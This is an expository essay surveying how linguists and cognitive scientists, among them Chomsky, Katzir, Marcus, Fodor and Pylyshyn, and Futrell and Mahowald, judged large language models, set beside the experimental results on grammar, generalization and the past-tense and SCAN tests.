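# Linguists' and cognitive scientists' verdicts on large language models and how they fared

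## What language models are and what linguists mean by learning a language

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large amount of writing. Language models power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and since 2018 they have gone from finishing sentences to holding conversations, writing software and proving theorems. In that time, several of the best-known linguists and cognitive scientists said that these systems cannot learn a language, mean anything or reason. Others in the same fields expected the models to succeed, or welcomed their success when it came. Judging who was right requires some background on both language models and linguistics, partly because "learning a language" has a fairly exact meaning in linguistics but is used loosely almost everywhere else.

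### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the stem "So long and thanks for" as an example in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. The network takes the stem as input and scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example has a vocabulary of only four words: "all" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

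If the training text continues with "all", the model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word, here about 0.82. Had the text continued with "your", the error would have been about 1.9. The training program calculates this error for each word in a long stretch of text, supplying the true preceding words whatever the model predicted, and averages the results. It then works back through the network and shifts each of its internal numbers, called weights, by a tiny amount in the direction that would have made the correct words more probable. Nobody has to label the text, since the next word is the answer. Researchers often report the average error as perplexity, which is e raised to that average. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

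A language model can use its predictions to write text. The program draws a word at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text so far and runs the network again. After "So long and thanks for all", for example, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The model actually predicts tokens, which are often pieces of words. Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".

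Much of the dispute is about whether predicting words is too simple to produce anything interesting. Some words are hard to predict, such as those that complete two examples from Jurafsky and Martin. A good guess requires arithmetic for "The square root of 4 is", and knowing that Virginia Woolf wrote the book for "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which weighs every earlier word by its relevance to the current prediction, so a verb can depend on a subject many words back.

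Language models are trained to predict, but this leaves open what the network builds inside itself to predict well. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) calls confusing the training task with what the network builds a common misunderstanding. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, make a good comparison with people, who learn language from sound, though nobody infers that they can only represent sounds. The comparison removes a bad argument against the models, but experiments are needed to show whether they have a grammar.

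### From base model to agent

Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which is poor at conversation. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the later stages of training, writes that a base model asked for the capital of France may respond with "What is the capital of Germany?", because in web text one quiz question tends to follow another. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe a worse case, in which a base model can respond to a multiple-choice question with a wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong. By the standard of its training this is a good response, because textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake.

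Developers fix this by training the model further to answer requests. In instruction tuning, the model trains on pairs of an instruction and a good response, and training corrects only its errors in the response. Preference tuning uses two responses to the same request and pushes the model toward the one that people preferred.

Reasoning models need one more training step. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes the full sequence of instruction tuning, preference tuning and training against checkable answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about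 something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

It is less clear how much new ability the last step adds. When Verma measured it, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The training had made the model use its best method more often without teaching it new methods. The models were small and trained on a handful of processors, so the result may not hold for the largest laboratories' training runs.

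An agent is a model, now usually a reasoning model, inside a software loop that gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer for running code. The loop feeds the tools' output back to the model as text, and the model generates the next action.

These stages matter because critics based several of their verdicts on one kind of model, while later tests used another. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that researchers can read grammaticality out of a base model's probabilities, yet the model seems unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked. It gains this ability after instruction tuning, even on a small dataset that contains no grammaticality judgments. The result of a grammar test can therefore depend on whether the experimenter questions the model or examines its probabilities.

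Research on reasoning has the same problem. Chan and colleagues list 23 studies as representative of the field, and 12 of them tested only base models. They argue that these findings cannot simply be applied to instruction-tuned models, which are trained toward a different goal. That seems right, and a base model's correct deductions are also weak evidence, since they, like its errors, may be a by-product of imitating text.

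By late 2026, the ordinary fluency of the leading models is no longer in question. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald wrote in April that people can have long, coherent conversations with them and that it is hard to maintain that they do not understand language at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops in December 2025, still listed multi-day projects and mathematics that calls for novel insight among the things models could not do. That list soon became dated, as agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models still make up facts, however, which was also on the list.

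### What counts as knowing a language

Fluent output is only indirect evidence of what many linguists study. Generative grammar, which Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, has shaped the debate more than any other tradition. It describes a language as a system of rules in the mind. In 1957 Chomsky offered the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is nonsense, but English speakers hear it as well formed, while they hear "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" as a jumble. Presumably nobody had encountered either string before, so a tally of past strings cannot tell them apart, and grammaticality must be something other than frequency.

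The statistical models of that time predicted a word from the one or two before it, mostly by counting, and could not make this distinction. Futrell and Mahowald think many linguists still assume that modern networks fail in the same way. They compare this to citing the Wright brothers' flights as proof that jets cannot cross the Atlantic. A modern model assigns probabilities to sentences that were not in its training data, and researchers can test whether those probabilities follow the grammar. They usually do this with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one detail that makes one grammatical and the other not. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

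A second distinction, from 1965, is between competence and performance. Competence is a speaker's idealized knowledge of the grammar, while performance is what the speaker actually says and understands, including slips of the tongue and mistakes caused by distraction or memory lapses. A speaker who loses track of a long English sentence may still know English grammar.

The generative tradition's most principled reason for indifference to language models is that text is a record of performance. If competence differs greatly from performance, a network that imitates text perfectly may have acquired something quite unlike what a speaker knows. Millière credits this argument to the philosopher Gabe Dupre and stresses that it depends on the gap being large. Many researchers, including the psychologist Michael Tomasello, do not believe the gap is that large, and for them a good model of usage might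 reveal a fair amount about the underlying knowledge.

The distinction also makes it easy to judge machines unfairly. Experimenters attribute people's mistakes on a grammar test to performance, but may conclude from a network's mistakes that it has no competence. Millière calls this "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for the habit of measuring a nonhuman system against an exaggerated view of human abilities.

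Rules of grammar operate on hierarchical structure. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer to it. The speaker has to treat "the keys to the cabinet" as a single unit with a main noun inside it. These units nest, so "the keys to the cabinet in the hall" still takes "are". A transformer receives the words as a sequence, with no brackets marking the units, so agreement across an intervening noun became a favourite test. The experimenter feeds the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is".

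Linguists also ask how people come to know such things. "He" can be Tom in "Tom ate pizza while he was dancing", but not in "He ate pizza while Tom was dancing". Every English speaker knows this, though hardly anyone was told it. Children rarely hear what a sentence cannot mean, and what they do hear fits many possible grammars. Yet they settle on the right one quickly, and in much the same way across languages. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, children must therefore be born with some of this knowledge. Nativism is the general view that much of the structure of language is innate. On this view, universal grammar is the innate endowment that limits which languages a child can learn.

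Researchers still disagree about how poor the stimulus is. According to Millière, estimates of the speech that infants hear range from one to 3,300 hours a year, depending partly on the culture and partly on what researchers count as meaningful input. Large models are trained on hundreds of billions or trillions of words, 10,000 to 100,000 times what a child gets. Their success is therefore evidence against the claim that no learner could pick up grammar from examples alone, but it does little to settle whether children could do so from the much smaller amount they hear. To test that, researchers have to train models on about as much language as a child gets. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because a child also sees the world and has people to talk to, while most of these models have only text.

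### Two old camps, and whose question is whose

The dispute between symbolic and connectionist accounts of the mind is much older than today's language models. On the symbolic account, thought works by applying rules to symbols and variables, roughly as algebra does. Early programs worked this way. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from 1971, parsed typed English commands and moved blocks around in a simple simulated world. Programs like it did well with small vocabularies but failed easily outside them. Connectionism models the mind with networks that start with few or no explicit rules and learn from examples. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks could not account for thought unless they merely implemented a symbolic system. Two years later the psychologist Jeffrey Elman published work on learning language through prediction, using networks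 that were tiny by present standards. Today's language models descend from the connectionist approach, and many people on both sides have taken the models' success or failure to show which approach is right.

Linguists and cognitive scientists are experts on some of the questions in that quarrel, including what a language is and how children learn one. They also know how to test a mind, and what a wrong answer does and does not reveal. The minimal pairs that researchers now use to test models came from linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald, who are enthusiastic about the models, still say that the linguistics literature has the best account of how people judge new sentences and how much human languages vary.

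What a larger model will be able to do next year depends on computing power, data, money and which new training methods work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements during 2025 came increasingly from further training after the base model and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A theory of syntax doesn't help forecast such improvements. It can predict performance only when it implies that some kind of system could never do some task, and a single system of that kind that does the task refutes the prediction.

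Millière reports that theoretical linguists had almost completely ignored experimental work on language models, even though much of that work addressed questions from linguistic theory. He draws on a count of the literature by the computational linguist Marco Baroni.

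## Generative linguists: prediction of text is not knowledge of language

Many generative linguists still think that a system that predicts text has learned which words tend to go together, and that this is not the same as knowing a language, however good the predictions become. Chomsky made this argument in 1957, long before large language models existed, and it gave theoretical linguists a reason to ignore them.

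### The 1957 argument

In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) asked what separates the grammatical strings of English from all others, and rejected three answers. They can't be the sentences somebody has recorded, because speakers constantly produce new ones. They can't be the meaningful ones, because "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless. They also can't be the strings that statistically resemble English. Chomsky assumed that no part of the "Colorless" sentence or its reversal had ever occurred, so a statistical model would have to treat the two as equally remote from English. Speakers, however, read the sentence with normal intonation and the reversal as a list of unrelated words, and they remember the sentence much more easily. A person may also never have heard "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", yet knows at once which one fits.

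Chomsky generalized from the examples, writing that if someone ranked all strings of a given length by how closely they approximate English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list.

The claim about the two famous strings turned out to be false. *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, by the computer scientist Peter Norvig, describes a simple statistical model that Fernando Pereira published in 2001. The model grouped words into categories, learned from newspaper text, and made the grammatical string about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal. Categories help because even if "green ideas" never appears in the training text, many other adjectives appear before plural nouns. Norvig then tried a cruder model, without categories, on books printed between 1800 and 1954, before Chomsky's sentence appeared, and the grammatical string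 was still about 10,000 times more probable.

Another of Chomsky's objections was correct. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment", the form of the verb depends on "she", and a speaker can put any number of "ever"s between them. A model that predicts each word from the last *n* words must fail once there are more than *n* "ever"s. Norvig accepts this, but points out that the objection applies only to models with a fixed, limited memory (Markov chains), not to all probabilistic models. Any rule-based grammar can be rewritten as a probabilistic model in which every probability is 0 or 1, so probabilistic models are at least as expressive as grammars.

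Chomsky was more cautious in 1957 than people tend to remember. In a footnote, he declined to call a richer relation between statistics and syntax "unthinkable" and said only that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws. Most of this caution was gone a decade later. Hao (2025) quotes him as saying in 1968 that the structures computational methods could realize were simply not those underlying the use of language. In 1969, in a line Norvig quotes, he called the notion of the "probability of a sentence" "entirely useless". At an MIT symposium in 2011, he objected to how researchers on statistical models did science, saying they had a new notion of success that amounted to "approximating unanalyzed data".

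A linguist who accepted all this would have expected neural networks trained on text to fail at syntax, and would have had a reason not to care if they succeeded. Both attitudes appear in the best-known attack on ChatGPT.

### The essay of March 2023

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in the *New York Times* about three months after ChatGPT's release. They allowed that such programs could help with computer programming or suggest rhymes for light verse, but otherwise thought very little of them. Ian Roberts is a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull was a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company.

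Chomsky and colleagues distinguish explanation from description and prediction. When someone drops an apple, "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, that gravity is the cause, and that without gravity the apple would not have fallen. They hold that machine learning only describes and predicts, while true intelligence explains. They call prediction without explanation "pseudoscience", even when it succeeds.

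This is a defensible view of what science is for, but it is incomplete as a claim about ChatGPT, because a network trained to predict might come to represent causes if doing so improved its predictions. The three authors state that machine learning posits no causal mechanisms, but they offer no evidence about what the networks contain.

They next argue that a child develops a grammar quickly, unconsciously and from "minuscule data", thanks to what they call a genetically installed operating system. This is the poverty of the stimulus again, and it is probably the most durable argument in the essay. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, call the child's fluency after so little exposure the central mystery of language learning. The argument doesn't require the models to fail at anything, since even a model with flawless English wouldn't explain that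 fluency if it needed far more input than a child gets.

The essay contains one example that any reader could have tested on ChatGPT. In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would be the one talking, but without "Bill" the sentence means that John is too stubborn for others to talk to him. Chomsky and colleagues thought a program might well get the shorter sentence wrong by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate". Since "John ate" means that John ate something or other, the program might conclude that John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other. The correct explanations of language, they wrote, "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". They did not report trying the sentence on ChatGPT. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did so within days and thought it handled the sentence well, as he wrote in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*.

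A subtler argument, about impossible languages, starts from universal grammar. One could invent a language that forms questions by reversing the order of all the words, but no child would acquire it in the normal way, because its rule operates on the sequence of words and ignores the units they form. Chomsky and colleagues say that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If that is true, success with English doesn't support the models as theories of the human mind, because a system that would have learned the reversed language just as easily can't explain why human languages never work that way. Researchers have since tested the premise, and they still dispute the results.

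The three authors then extend this point to facts, complaining that machine learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. This argument is much weaker, since people can learn both too. Aaronson remarks that a system given false training data could hardly avoid learning falsehoods.

Finally, Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to transform Mars so that people could live there, and it summarized both sides. When he asked for its own view, it replied that it had none. Asked whether its moral indifference was immoral, it assigned responsibility to the people who design and use it. Chomsky and colleagues called this "something like the banality of evil" and compared it to the excuse of just following orders. Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, answered that the company had deliberately trained ChatGPT to avoid taking sides because it was a consumer product.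 This seems right. The evasiveness came from the later stages of training, so the exchange is evidence of OpenAI's policy and reveals little about what prediction can produce.

The essay said that programs like ChatGPT have "ineradicable defects". The predictions of machine learning systems would "always be superficial and dubious", and developers would keep struggling to make their programs both creative and acceptable, because the programs are "constitutionally unable" to balance the two. Real understanding could not arrive while such programs dominated the field, though machines of some other kind might achieve it one day. The last sentence mentions the systems' "linguistic incompetence". These claims about performance go well beyond the claim that ChatGPT explains nothing about people. But they come without dates or tests, and apart from the sentence about John, it is hard to tell what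 result would have counted against them.

Linguists were divided over the essay. Christopher Manning, a professor of linguistics who has spent much of his career on computational models of language, said it was a little sad to see a profound innovator "now conservatively trying to block exciting new approaches". Aaronson, who quotes the remark, had expected other critics of language models to defend the essay and was surprised that many refused. Linguists had also been divided over Chomsky's remarks of 2011. In *Straw men and Bee Science*, a post on the blog Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman explained why he mostly shared Norvig's irritation with the remarks.

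### Correct and probable

Other generative linguists have made the case with more care, largely in response to colleagues who went to the opposite extreme. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi claimed that language models are better theories of human language than anything from generative grammar. Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, wrote a reply the same year, and in 2024 Katzir and Danny Fox answered a similar claim by two psychologists. Katzir's position had barely moved by January 2026. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, a lecture to fellow generative linguists, uses four strings to separate what is correct from what is probable:

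| String | Correct? | Probable? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim danced | yes | yes |
| The key to the cabinets were missing | no | yes |
| The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | yes | no |
| The a dog saw | no | no |

People often say things like "The key to the cabinets were missing", though on reflection they agree that it is a mistake. A sentence about absconding lettuce is unlikely but breaks no rule. Speakers can therefore tell how likely a sentence is from whether it is grammatical, whereas language models, Katzir says, "only output probabilities". This is Chomsky's argument from 1957 that grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be scattered throughout a list ranked by probability. Pereira's result does not refute it, because a model can rank one famous pair correctly and still give an ungrammatical string about keys a higher probability than a grammatical one about lettuce.

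Minimal pairs solve part of the problem, because both sentences share a topic and its rarity cancels out. But speakers can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. A stronger reply is that a model's probability for a sentence differs from its probability for the word "yes" after the question "Is this sentence grammatical?"

A system that outputs only probabilities can therefore still distinguish correctness from likelihood. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular model does so reliably.

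Katzir also relies on the distinction between competence and performance. Most people cannot follow "The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran" at first, but with time and a pencil they can work out that the bee stung the dog, the dog bit the cat, and so on. Katzir argues that a language model has no such division, so its errors show gaps in what it knows. That was a reasonable claim about the ChatGPT of 2023, but it is harder to maintain for reasoning models, which often correct their first attempts.

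The most interesting of these arguments concerns what training rewards. Katzir describes good science as a search for the hypothesis *H* that makes this sum as small as possible, given the data *D*:

|*H*| + |*D* : *H*|

The first term is the length of the hypothesis, and the second is the length of what must be added to it to reproduce the data. Take the strings "aabbbccddd", "abbcdd" and "aaaabccccd". A plain list of them reproduces the data, but it grows with every new string. The hypothesis "any sequence of letters" is very short but leaves almost everything to specify. The best hypothesis is that the letters come in alphabetical order from *a* to *d*, with as many *c*'s as *a*'s and as many *d*'s as *b*'s. ChatGPT missed this pattern in 2023, and its continuations included *e*'s. Katzir attributes the failure to prediction training, which reduces only the second term and does not favor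 simpler hypotheses. He reports that neural networks do better when their training includes both terms, so he objects to the training goal and not to networks in general.

A decent reply is that the missing term, |*H*|, may be present in effect although nobody wrote it into the training goal. Large networks could in principle fit almost any pattern, but Futrell and Mahowald note that in practice the networks softly prefer some patterns to others, a discovery that surprised even specialists in learning theory. They liken these preferences to a Bayesian prior, the plausibility a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. A prior that favours simple hypotheses plays the same mathematical role as |*H*|. Someone would still have to show that simplicity for a network resembles simplicity for a child.

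Some linguists agree with the generative linguists that language models are not theories of language, but for different reasons. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, quotes Fox and Katzir's claim that an account which cannot derive properties such as the competence–performance distinction "cannot be considered a scientific theory at all". He objects that this standard would also rule out several established schools of grammar, including Chomsky's own. He considers these schools theories, though bad ones. To argue that language models are not theories, he imagines a perfect replica of someone's brain. It would do everything the person can do with language and would be a masterpiece of engineering, but linguists would still have to explain how it worked. Yet Müller also thinks that the models' success makes claims of innate grammar less plausible, which is roughly the conclusion Fox and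 Katzir were trying to prevent.

### "Useless for linguistics"

*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, December 2025) calls language models "useless for linguistics" and uninformative about how children acquire language. The paper responds to an article in which Futrell and Mahowald had urged linguists to take the models seriously. It argues that the models are nothing new, since the mathematician Andrei Markov published a probabilistic analysis of the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. Human language, it argues, depends instead on a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, whether or not anyone speaks them aloud.

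Bolhuis and colleagues add an argument from child development that the 2023 essay lacked. At some stages children use structures that do not occur in the adult speech around them, and the critics see nothing similar in the way models learn. They also compare the roughly 20 watts of a human brain with the 70 megawatts of a data centre in Memphis. Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists often train small models of their own, using about 36 cents' worth of electricity. Bolhuis and colleagues end by granting that a language model may quack like a duck, but "in its current probabilistic form, it can never be one". By this point the critics were no longer predicting that models would be linguistically incompetent, and the dispute had moved to what lay behind the models' competent output.

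In their response of April 2026, Futrell and Mahowald argue that much of this rests on a single piece of reasoning, which they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. A language is a formal system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models that learn from the surface statistics of strings.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that surface statistics are not enough to characterize language in the sense of (1).
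4. Therefore, language models do not model language in that sense.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises. Premise 2 is about what a model learns from, and premise 3 is about what a summary of surface statistics can capture. Reaching 4 requires a further premise, that a system that learns from strings can represent only the statistics of strings. A probabilistic context-free grammar shows that this is false, because it is a set of ordinary hierarchical rules with a probability attached to each. Suppose a noun phrase is either a bare noun, with probability 0.8, or an adjective followed by another noun phrase, with probability 0.2. "Colorless green ideas" uses the adjective rule twice and the noun rule once, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, before multiplying in the probabilities of the individual words. If the only other rules put a verb and an adverb after the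 noun phrase, the full sentence gets a small positive probability and its reversal gets zero. Norvig notes that James Horning had shown by 1969 that a learner can acquire grammars of this kind, so the counterexample dates from about the same time as Chomsky's dismissal of sentence probabilities.

The counterexample proves that a probabilistic learner can have a grammar, but only studying transformers can show whether they learn one. The label "strawman" fits Bolhuis and colleagues fairly well where they treat "probabilistic" and "hierarchical" as opposites. It does not fit their point about child development, Katzir's point about simplicity, or the argument from how little data children learn from, because none of these relies on that mistake.

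Futrell and Mahowald concede much of the generative linguists' case. They agree that language models do not replace linguistic theory or refute innate biases, but they deny that these biases must be rigid and specific to language. They would count it as "a striking victory for generativism" if networks turned out to have arrived at the formal structures that linguists had proposed. Chesi (2025) goes further and holds that the success of certain models already supports several key intuitions of the generative tradition. That is hard to reconcile with the history. Futrell and Mahowald point out that a connectionist from the 1980s could say today's models were the plan all along, but a generative linguist of the same period could not.

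Ramchand (2025) also denies that the models are a rival theory, but she urges generative linguists to work out how competence is linked to the various aspects of performance. Their theory would then have consequences for what speakers say and understand, which would make it easier to test against people and perhaps also against machines.

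## Symbolic cognitive science: networks without rules and variables will fail to generalize

Generative linguists doubted that a network could learn a grammar by predicting text. Other sceptics, mostly psychologists and philosophers, distrusted neural networks however they were trained. They held the symbolic view of thought, in which rules apply to variables. For example, *x* + *x* = 2*x* is true for any number. Ordinary networks have no built-in rules or variables, so these sceptics expected them to fail on cases unlike their training examples. This prediction is easier to test than most of what Chomsky said about language models, and researchers began testing it on English verbs in the 1980s.

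### The past tense

Children learning English first use a handful of past tenses, mostly irregular ones such as "came" and "went", and get them right. Later they start saying "comed" or "camed", and if an experimenter teaches them the made-up verb "rick", they tend to give its past tense as "ricked". Eventually the correct irregular forms come back. Many psychologists thought that children in the middle stage had learned a rule, "add *-ed*", and were applying it too widely.

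In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) described a network that went through the same stages without storing any rule. It had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's root and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Training began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through these, Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network for another 190 passes.

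After the new verbs were added, the network began to regularize the irregular verbs it had just learned, and for about 20 passes it favoured forms like "gived" over the correct ones. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Like preschoolers, it also tended to leave verbs ending in *t* or *d* unchanged, as if they all worked like "hit". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule may only describe what speakers do. They compared it to the regular pattern of a honeycomb, which comes from balls of wax pressing against one another and not from a plan.

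The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a critique of about 120 pages. They argued that the network was the wrong explanation for the children's errors, because its own errors came from the sudden switch to mostly regular verbs in its training. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their training schedule exaggerated the switch, though they thought the rapid growth of a child's vocabulary made it roughly realistic. Pinker and Prince also pointed out that the network could learn rules found in no human language. Because its only input was sound, it had to treat "ring" and "wring" alike, although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung".

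The longest-lasting objection concerned new verbs. The network produced bizarre past tenses for a few verbs, such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". The rule "add *-ed* to the stem" cannot produce "membled", because "stem" is a variable and the rule leaves whatever fills it unchanged. English speakers add *-ed* to the odd-sounding "ploamph" as reliably as to the ordinary-sounding "plip", but the network did much worse on verbs that didn't resemble those in its training. Rumelhart and McClelland already had a partial answer. In a classic experiment, young children gave the regular form for only 51 percent of invented verbs. That could excuse the network's frequent failures, but not its bizarre errors, which are of a kind children almost never make.

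Pinker and Prince's conclusion was narrower than people often remember. When Harnad questioned their argument in *Pinker & Prince on Rules & Learning* (1988), they replied that they had claimed only that children do not learn the past tense the way such networks do, not that the networks could not learn it in principle. The dispute went on for decades, with McClelland and Patterson still arguing the connectionist side in 2002 and Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looking back on 25 years of research that the network had prompted. The network showed that behaviour can closely follow a rule that is not stored anywhere, which weakened every later argument that infers rules in the head directly from orderly behaviour.

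### "John loves the girl"

In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a more general argument, which does not depend on the flaws of any one network:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity.
2. It can hardly be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
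3. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, as the two sentences do.
4. Thoughts therefore have a structure like that of sentences, and thinking operates on this structure. This is the "language of thought".
5. Connectionist models do without such structure, so the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level that psychology describes.

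Fodor and Pylyshyn ask the reader to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. Someone who learned this way could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language this way. The argument also avoids a weakness in older ones, which relied on people's ability to understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists could reply to those that real people get lost after two or three nested clauses, but they could not so easily deny that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John."

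Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a connectionist can't explain systematicity by giving the network one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved". Nothing connects the two units, they say, so a network could easily have one without the other.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) note in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* that "love" means something different in "Mosquitoes love the girl" and "The girl loves mosquitoes". Similarly, green tea is more yellow than green, and to think twice is to hesitate. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed for some of this by requiring only that a word contribute *approximately* the same meaning to each sentence, but a looser requirement is easier to meet without a system of strict rules.

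*Systematicity redux* states the dilemma that the argument poses for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not an alternative to one. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to accept networks as a description of the hardware, and both sides agreed that simple units can be wired into a general-purpose computer. The argument therefore implies that a network will fail at something only if we add the premise that a network trained on examples will not develop symbolic structure by itself.

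### Marcus and the training space

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who became the best-known critic of language models, started out in the past-tense debate. In the preface to *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) recalls choosing to study at MIT after hearing Pinker lecture on that debate. He also complains that people thought he was arguing against all networks, when his results counted against only one kind.

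In his central experiment, from 1997, Marcus trained small networks to repeat a number, so that 12 gives 12, with the numbers written in binary. The training examples were all even. The networks then correctly repeated some even numbers that were not in the training examples, but they failed on every odd number, typically answering 14 when given 15. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. The last digit of an even number is always 0, so the examples had trained the unit for that digit to stay off. Adding units and layers did not help. Marcus concluded that such networks can fill in gaps within the region their examples cover, which he called the training space, but cannot extend a pattern beyond it. A system with a variable can, because the rule "output *x*" applies to any input.

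The even numbers fit the rule "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" just as well, so the network's answers were consistent with everything it had seen. It lacked the human preference for the simpler rule. Katzir similarly complains that prediction training does not reward simplicity.

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, applied the idea to the much larger networks of the day. He listed ten weaknesses, most of them qualified with "thus far", and traced many of them to the old problem of generalizing outside the training space, for which he wrote there was still "no general solution within deep learning". For example, a person who hears the invented word "schmister" defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately say who has one. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. He wanted to keep networks as one tool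 among many.

The claim about definitions no longer holds. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe how language models learn new tasks from a few examples in their prompt, without changing their weights. Models now routinely use newly defined words. Marcus kept the broader argument. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann, he again cited the experiment with even numbers and said of language models that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function." He recommended combining networks with classical, rule-based AI.

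The argument is hard to extend to language models because nobody can say where their training space ends. In the even-number example, anyone could say in advance which tests lay outside the training space. When a model is trained on trillions of words, a critic can explain any success after the fact by saying that the data must have included something similar, and any failure by saying that the test lay outside the training space. To make a prediction, the critic has to control the network's training data.

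### Teaching a network to jump

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the computational linguist Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a small invented language of commands. It has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each with a single correct sequence of actions. For instance, "jump left" means turn left and jump, and "jump thrice" means jump, jump, jump. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest, dividing the commands differently in each experiment.

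| What was new in the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that require longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", a command that training had shown only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", a command that training had shown only by itself | 1.2% |

The last two results are the most revealing. The networks had never seen the command "turn left" combined with anything, but they had often produced the action of turning left, because commands like "walk left" require it. They had produced the jumping action only when given "jump" by itself. After learning "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", they couldn't carry out "jump twice".

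Accuracy rose gradually as more combined "jump" commands were added to training. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3 percent of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4 percent. A system that had found the rule would have improved all at once. Even a network that did well with "turn left" made strange mistakes, such as getting "jump right and turn left" wrong but "jump right and turn left twice" right. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules.

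This was the best experimental support the symbolic argument had received, but it had weak points. Lake and Baroni admitted that a network trained on "jump" only in isolation might have no evidence that jumping was the same sort of action as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. A follow-up experiment, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), used only familiar words in new arrangements and found considerably more generalization, though it was still not systematic. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks also did better, but their errors followed no system. All of these networks were also trained from scratch, with no exposure to English before the experiments.

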